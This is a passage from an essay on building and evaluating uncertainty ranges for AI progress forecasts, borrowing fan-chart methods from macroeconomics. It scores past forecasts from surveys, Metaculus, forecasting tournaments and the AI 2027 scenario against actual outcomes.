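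Some evidence suggests that the skew of a survey contains information. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2018), in *Predictable Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts and Their Impact Across Asset Classes*, found that the skew among economists' forecasts strongly predicted how US economic data would differ from expectations. They suggest that some forecasters have private information and shade their published numbers for strategic reasons. The same may be true of AI experts, since some work at the companies whose progress they predict. But researchers can learn what a given skew means in economic surveys by repeatedly comparing forecasts with new data, and nobody has such a record for surveys about AI.

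Surveys also ask about fixed dates, which may not be the dates a user needs. In *Constructing fan charts from the ragged edge of SPF forecasts*, Clark, Ganics and Mertens built models that turn single-number forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters into expectations and uncertainty for any horizon. That survey has run for decades. An AI forecaster who has expert answers for 2026 and 2030 and wants a range for 2028 has to interpolate with much less data.

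### Scenarios with and without probabilities

Scenarios avoid the estimation problem because they don't need a variance. CFG, a European think tank, built a set for advanced AI from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research and development at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits to AI development. The team discarded any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups.

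CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive", and its selection method shows why forecasters shouldn't count them as if they were equally likely. Two of its rules removed futures without automated AI research if they had an escalating race between the US and China or lacked a reliable way to align advanced AI with its developers' goals. These rules remove 192 of the 512 possible combinations. This raises the share with automated research from half to 80%, but the increase isn't evidence about whether automated research will happen. CFG also left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse because it considered them plausible but less useful to policymakers.

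A set of scenarios like this can test whether a plan works in several different futures, but it can't provide a 90% quantile. Sarma and colleagues suggest pairing scenarios with observable triggers so that planners know when to revise their assumptions. For example, if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automated more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider scenarios in which AGI arrives late. This approach works without probabilities assigned in advance, but only if planners have enough time to react after a trigger.

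To get a distribution from scenarios, the forecaster has to weight them. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into types that would suit this. "Scaling maximalists" think today's methods plus more computing power will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas, and expect it either between the mid-2030s and the 2040s or, if they are more sceptical, in the 2050s or later. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 2028–2033 for the first group, 2035–2050 for the second and 2050–2100 for the third:

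| Weights on the three groups | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 2029 | 2037 | 2075 |
| 55%, 30%, 15% | 2029 | 2032 | 2067 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight to the first group brings the median forward by about five years but hardly changes the early end. The median shifts this much because it lies near the gap between the first two groups. In such a case, publishing the weights is more informative than publishing the median.

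Sarma and colleagues describe one more type, economic sceptics, who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly even if its capabilities advance fast. Their forecasts don't belong in this mixture because they are about a different event. Including them would lengthen the late tail for AGI without any evidence that AGI will come later.

Forecasters who weight whole models, such as those at the AI Futures Project, also have to rely on judgement. Sarma and colleagues point out that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI.

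### Intervals from past surprises

A forecaster can also skip the risk factors and use past errors directly. If the next error is equally likely to take any position in a ranking with $n$ past errors, the chance that it falls between the lowest and the highest of them is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Nine past forecasts therefore give an 80% interval without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Four give only a 60% interval.

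When an interval is built from past forecast errors, most of its apparent skew can come from a bias that the forecaster could have corrected. Suppose a forecaster's nine past errors, measured as outcome minus forecast, range from −0.7 to +1.8 doublings, with a median of +0.4. Around a new forecast of three doublings, the interval runs from 2.3 to 4.8, which is 0.7 below the forecast and 1.8 above it. Because the past forecasts were usually too low, the forecaster should first move the centre up to 3.4. The same interval then extends 1.1 doublings below the centre and 1.4 above it.

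The method fails if the future is less predictable than the past. Ohnsorge and colleagues make this criticism of all ranges based only on past errors. Such ranges are objective but don't respond to current conditions. The method also needs nine independent forecast errors. Nine forecasts of the same year would probably all miss in the same direction, so they would count for little more than one.

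### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining sources helps most when their errors are independent, and in AI forecasting they seldom are. Panel experts, Metaculus users and the builders of simulation models can all read the same METR chart of time horizons. If $n$ sources are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as an average of

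$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. With five sources and a correlation of 0.7, this is 1.3. If each source has an error of one doubling, the average has an error of 0.87 doublings, not the 0.45 that independent sources would give.

Agreement between methods is easy to overrate for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute models. They also mention a European assessment that reached similar dates after "reviewing the same evidence", so it appears to add little independent support. They acknowledge that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. They warn about using investment as a signal, because the companies that spend the most on AI often predict the earliest dates. Optimistic forecasts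 attract money, and people then cite the spending as evidence for the forecasts.

The World Bank's method partly guards against double counting, because its regressions separate the surprises in each variable from those in the others. A shock that hits both shares and oil therefore counts only once. The older IMF weights came from a separate regression for each factor and ignored such overlaps. AI forecasters lack the data for either method, but they can group sources by the evidence behind them. If four forecasts extrapolate METR's trend and a fifth relies on how slowly past technologies spread, equal weights for each forecast would give METR's data 80% of the total, while equal weights for each body of evidence would give them 50%. The best figure is probably in between, because four forecasts based on the same data can still cancel out some of each other's errors.

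Shared evidence can also make the fan too narrow. When experts all adopt the same chart, their disagreement shrinks even if the chart is no more reliable than before, and the survey ratio in $\varphi$ falls below 1. Similarly, in 2010 the PBO thought that the spread of private forecasts probably understated the true uncertainty about the Canadian economy. A sensible safeguard is to let survey agreement narrow the fan only after forecast errors have also shrunk.

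### False precision and hidden judgement

Bernanke's complaint about the Bank of England's fan charts applies even more strongly to the AI example, where the $\varphi$ of 1.35 looks like a measurement although all of its weights are invented. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would have given 1.2, and weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would have given 1.6. Before any skew, the upper end of the 80% interval would be 64 hours with the first set and 74 with the second. The forecaster can therefore defend "about 70 hours", but not 67. The formula is still useful for deciding which inputs to work on. Refining the weights would change the upper end by a few hours, while a better record of past errors could change it by a hundred hours.

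Forecasters can also hide an opinion in their choice of weights. Ohnsorge and colleagues calculated a 70% chance that global growth in 2016 would fall below a baseline of about 2.5% using their own weights, and an 85% chance using weights estimated in the older way. Their results also depend on the order in which the variables enter the regressions, because the method attributes a shared movement to the variable that comes first. They allow forecasters who disagree with the market to adjust $\varphi$ and the weights, but a reader who sees only the finished fan can't tell whether anyone has adjusted them.

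The IMF's 2009 chart of the balance of risks is a good model for combining sources. It had a bar for each measured factor and separate bars for "additional risks" in 2009 and 2010, which staff set by judgement to cover dangers they couldn't easily quantify. Readers could see how much of the skew came from data and how much from opinion. In AI forecasts, most of the skew would often come from opinion, and forecasters should tell readers when it does.

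### A procedure for a careful forecaster

1. Define the quantity, the date and the rule for deciding the outcome. Choose the scale, such as doublings, before choosing the range.
2. Set the central forecast, and correct it for any consistent bias in earlier forecasts.
3. Collect past errors from forecasts made equally far ahead, and count several forecasts of the same event as roughly one. If only a handful remain, widen the interval to allow for that.
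4. List the other sources and group them by the evidence they rely on. Fix a weight for each group, and one for everything unexplained, before looking at the current readings.
5. Calculate $\varphi$. Use a ratio of 1 for any source without enough history to show what is normal, and for any market beyond its last liquid contract.
6. Measure each skew from its own average. If it isn't clear whether a factor speeds up or slows down AI progress, leave its skew out.
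7. Treat large breaks, such as a halt to training or a sudden acceleration, as separate scenarios with stated probabilities. Mix them with the fan instead of stretching one side of it, and remove from the past errors any that came from similar breaks.
8. Publish the range with and without the judgemental adjustments, and keep both so that anyone can score them later.

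## Have the published intervals held up?

One outcome is not enough to judge an 80% interval, because even a good one should miss a fifth of the time. We need a set of intervals with known outcomes, and if the intervals are skewed, we also need to check which side each miss fell on.

### Misses above and below

One outcome in ten should fall below an 80% interval and one in ten above it. Suppose a forecaster has published 50 such intervals, and 40 outcomes fell inside while ten fell above. Coverage is exactly 80%, but ten outcomes passed the upper end instead of the expected five, and none fell below the lower end. Someone who used the upper ends to prepare for fast progress would have been underprepared twice as often as expected.

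Counting misses ignores how wide the intervals were and how far away the outcomes landed. A forecaster could get perfect coverage by publishing absurdly wide intervals four times out of five and absurdly narrow ones the rest of the time. The interval score closes that loophole. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss with probability $\alpha$, and an outcome $x$, it is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

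Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each unit of overshoot costs ten times as much as a unit of width. Raising the upper end slightly adds that amount to the width and saves ten times as much whenever the outcome lies above it. The two effects balance when the chance of an outcome above $u$ is 10%, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true 10% and 90% quantiles. That makes the score proper, like Metaculus's, under the definition in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). (A slide presentation by Gneiting multiplies the whole score by $2\alpha$, which doesn't change the ranking of intervals with the same $\alpha$.)

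The score can test the skew in the earlier fan-chart example, whose interval ran from 2.08 to 4.66 doublings in a year. A symmetric bell curve with the same mode of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 gives an interval from 1.72 to 4.28.

| Interval | Score if the outcome is 1.9 | Score if it is 3 | Score if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, 2.08 to 4.66 | 4.38 | 2.58 | 5.98 |
| Symmetric, 1.72 to 4.28 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 9.76 |

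After a year with 5 doublings, the skewed interval scores much better because it misses by 0.34 instead of 0.72. After a year with 1.9 doublings, it scores worse because the forecaster had raised its lower end. Skewing the interval improves the average score only if the risk really was one-sided. The skewed interval's score averages 3.53 against 3.76 for the symmetric one if the skewed distribution is correct, and 3.75 against 3.51 if the symmetric distribution is correct (lower is better). The choice therefore changes the average score by about 0.24 a year, while the difference between the two scores typically varies by about 1.6 from one year to the next. Even if the skew is right, it would take roughly 180 independent outcomes for its average advantage to reach two standard errors.

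The documentation for *interval_score*, a software function, describes an option to report the penalties for width, over-prediction and under-prediction separately. This helps with skewed forecasts, where a single average can hide a large penalty on one side. Forecasters should also score time horizons in doublings, because one large overshoot measured in hours would outweigh all the other errors.

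### Two sets of amateur ranges

An analyst can sometimes find that ranges are too narrow before anyone knows the outcome. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. A range of 0% to 100% was certain to be right, but readers gave ranges so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the true answer, whatever it turns out to be. One such question could be bad luck, but Carlini found the same overconfidence throughout the survey.

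A larger survey has since been graded, and its ranges did much better. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to forecast the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, mostly people early in their careers who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They could add 80% intervals to their central forecasts:

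| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
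| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On average, 77% of the intervals contained the actual outcome, which is close to the target. But only 37% of the answers included a valid interval, and the people who gave one may have been more careful forecasters. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the coverage shown for that benchmark may be out of date.

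The revenue forecast did worst. Its median was too low by almost a factor of two, so most of the intervals that missed were presumably too low. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline, which put combined revenue at $4.7 billion using an August figure for OpenAI, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's baseline, and the same growth from the correct one would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so the forecast would still have been much too low with the correct baseline.

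Some RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the benchmark's estimated maximum, and the forecasters' explanations suggest they hadn't considered a ceiling. On FrontierMath, the release of OpenAI's o3 model partway through the survey moved the median forecast from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Professional forecasters and experts have mostly underestimated benchmark scores. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the predicted distributions. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated the scores.

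The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose compute forecasts appeared earlier, gives more detail. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group gave to what AI achieved:

| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
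|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the benchmark figures are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, the actual scores would have been above the superforecasters' 80% intervals for MATH and MMLU and inside the interval for QuALITY. The experts' intervals would have contained all three scores. Superforecasters also gave the Olympiad medal much less than a 10% chance.

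The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The low AI forecasts therefore don't come from a general habit of underestimating new technology, and correcting for such a habit everywhere would have made the climate forecasts worse.

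Recent panel forecasts have also been low. In a survey in November and December 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

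That apparent five years of progress in a few weeks rests on few problems. A reader commented on the post that the set had 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before. The benchmark's problems also change over time. Because the question uses the best result so far, an easy set can raise the answer, but a later set that produces lower scores can't reduce it. The median was still too low for the question as written, but the jump in ability was probably smaller than the jump in scores.

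LEAP's forecast for time horizons may be further off by the time it resolves. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May. That is nearly nine-tenths of the expected growth, measured in doublings, with almost eight months left. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. The median could still prove too low without the outcome falling outside the forecast interval, and measurements this close to the limits of METR's task suite are uncertain.

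### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast of fast progress is "AI 2027". The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the group later put the figure nearer 75%. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

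The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the results. They averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly kept pace. The authors preferred the lower figures because they thought computing power was less informative about AI's abilities. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve progress is compared with. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

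A scenario has no lower and upper bounds to test. If "AI 2027" described a fast case with a one-in-five chance, as Scott Alexander suggested, slower progress was the most likely result and isn't evidence against the authors' distributions. It is stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's original view, since 2027 was his median when the writing began.

Bolder individual predictions failed more clearly. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 on a form of AGI by the end of the year. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize math problems. People who announce bold predictions are not a random sample of forecasters, so their failures don't offset the panels' record.

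Metaculus users became more optimistic about "weakly general" AI between an earlier snapshot and October 2026, even though their median date moved from December 2026 to September 2027. A forecast for an event that hasn't happened should drift later as dates pass. Removing the probability on dates before late October 2026 from both forecasts moves the earlier median to about mid-2029 and the October 2026 median, as calculated earlier, to about October 2028.

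In an older set of Metaculus questions, forecasters guessed too high on some topics and too low on others. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set of 111 and looked up the quantile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. If forecasts are well calibrated, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A standard test found no significant departure from an even spread across all the questions, but the spread was uneven within categories. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out when the categories were combined.

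The overestimates were often large. When progress was slower than the median forecast, it was more likely to fall below the 10% quantile than between the 10% and 50% quantiles. With good calibration, four times as many outcomes should fall in the second range as in the first. The lower tails were therefore too thin, at least on the questions where Metaculus was too optimistic. Prieto cautions that some of the questions had little to do with AI progress, such as one that used a measure of computing power covering supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations.

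### Ranges that have held so far

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave a range of 2.5 to 9 months for the time horizon's doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months. The horizon grew from 15 minutes in early 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, which is 3.6 doublings of about four months each. So far, that is well inside the range and slightly faster than the median, though METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

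The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used a linear trend to estimate that AI would forecast as accurately as superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The best model tested had an average squared error of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

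By 2026 the institute considered its results more consistent with parity than with a clear lead for AI, which would put the event inside the interval. *The copier line*, a critique on a forecasting forum, disputes what the comparison measures. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, none demonstrably beat the market price they had been shown and 442 did worse, so a system that copied the price would have beaten most of them. Failing to find a difference between AI and superforecasters also doesn't show that they are equal, especially when the confidence intervals overlap this much. The range has probably held, but someone with a stricter definition of parity could say that the event hasn't happened.

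### The Bank of England's fans

Central banks can run these tests on far more data. Aikman and colleagues evaluated the Bank of England's fan charts from 2004 to early 2025, about 85 quarters that include a financial crisis and a pandemic. Like Prieto, they checked whether outcomes were evenly spread across the forecast distributions. Their tests allow for similar errors in neighbouring quarters.

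The fan charts for inflation passed all three versions of a test that covers all forecast horizons together. The fan charts for economic growth passed only one, probably the version that gives most weight to near-term forecasts. The quantile regressions that Aikman and colleagues built as an alternative passed all three versions for inflation but failed all three for growth.

In a direct comparison, the committee's inflation fans were more accurate than the regressions almost everywhere, except in the tails three years ahead, despite Bernanke's criticism of the committee's adjustments. For growth, the regressions were more accurate in the tails from one year ahead onwards.

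Good calibration doesn't show that the committee chose the skew well, because most of its skews were small and the width affects calibration more. Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, favours fan charts based on past errors and would use surveys to adjust their width, but argues that there is no convincing way to calibrate their skew. If that is true for British inflation, with decades of forecasts to examine, AI forecasters can't expect a few years of results to show them how to calibrate theirs.

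### What so few outcomes can show

If a forecaster is well calibrated, an average of eight out of ten independent 80% intervals will contain the outcome, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 1.3. A calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of six hits or fewer, and one whose intervals hold only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of eight or more. Counts for each tail are even less informative. With good calibration, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten outcomes falls above its interval, so the absence of such outcomes doesn't show that the upper ends were too high.

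AI outcomes are also far from independent. If misses have a correlation of 0.3, their number typically varies by 2.4 rather than 1.3. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same general ability. The survey's 906 intervals cover seven outcomes, and the five benchmark results may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

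The reports also overlap. Steinhardt's second-year evaluation included forecasts from the 2022 tournament, so the superforecasters' misses on MATH and MMLU appear in both reports.

Near-term results are also weak evidence about distant arrival dates, because a person can forecast next year's scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores matter. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in forecasting the research benchmarks.

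The early end of an AGI arrival forecast can be tested first, but a date passing without AGI is weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gave a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and another gave 5%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of only 95/75, or 1.27. The late ends of the ranges, which contain most of the skew, can't be tested for decades.

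### Centre, width or skew?

A lopsided record of misses doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster chose the wrong skew. This table shows where outcomes would fall, on average, if someone published symmetric bell-curve forecasts with various faults:

| Fault in the forecast | Below the 10% quantile | 10% to median | Median to 90% | Above the 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
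| Centre too low by half a standard deviation | 4% | 27% | 47% | 22% |
| Range two-thirds as wide as it should be | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Missing upward skew, with the median correct | 3% | 47% | 30% | 20% |

In the last row, the true spread is 1.5 times the forecast's spread above the median and two-thirds of it below. A forecast centred too low and one that omits the skew produce almost the same misses in the tails. But 69% of outcomes fall above the median of the forecast centred too low, compared with half for the one that omits the skew.

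By this test, the tournament's errors on AI were mainly in the central estimates, because both groups gave each of the four achievements less than a 50% chance. The AI Digest survey's results are less clear. Five of its seven outcomes were above the median forecast, which would happen by chance at least 23% of the time. Its ranges were typically about the right width, and its largest error, on revenue, was in the forecast level. Carlini's readers made their ranges too narrow. On Metaculus, the central estimates were too high for some kinds of question and too low for others, and some lower tails were too thin.

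Models can also miss because the central estimate for one input is wrong. Scott Alexander examined Cotra's 2020 compute model in a retrospective quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements. She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on an easy image-recognition task, and had said it was the input she was least sure about.

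None of these reviews scores skew separately from centre and width, so there is no evidence yet that forecasters' chosen skews have made AI forecasts more accurate. When an interval's centre is too low, adding skew is a worse fix than moving the whole interval up. Suppose growth follows a bell curve around 3.5 doublings with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster keeps publishing the symmetric interval around 3. Its average score is 3.96, where lower is better. Stretching the upper end by half a doubling improves the score to 3.69, but moving the whole interval up by the same amount improves it to 3.51 and also corrects the median.
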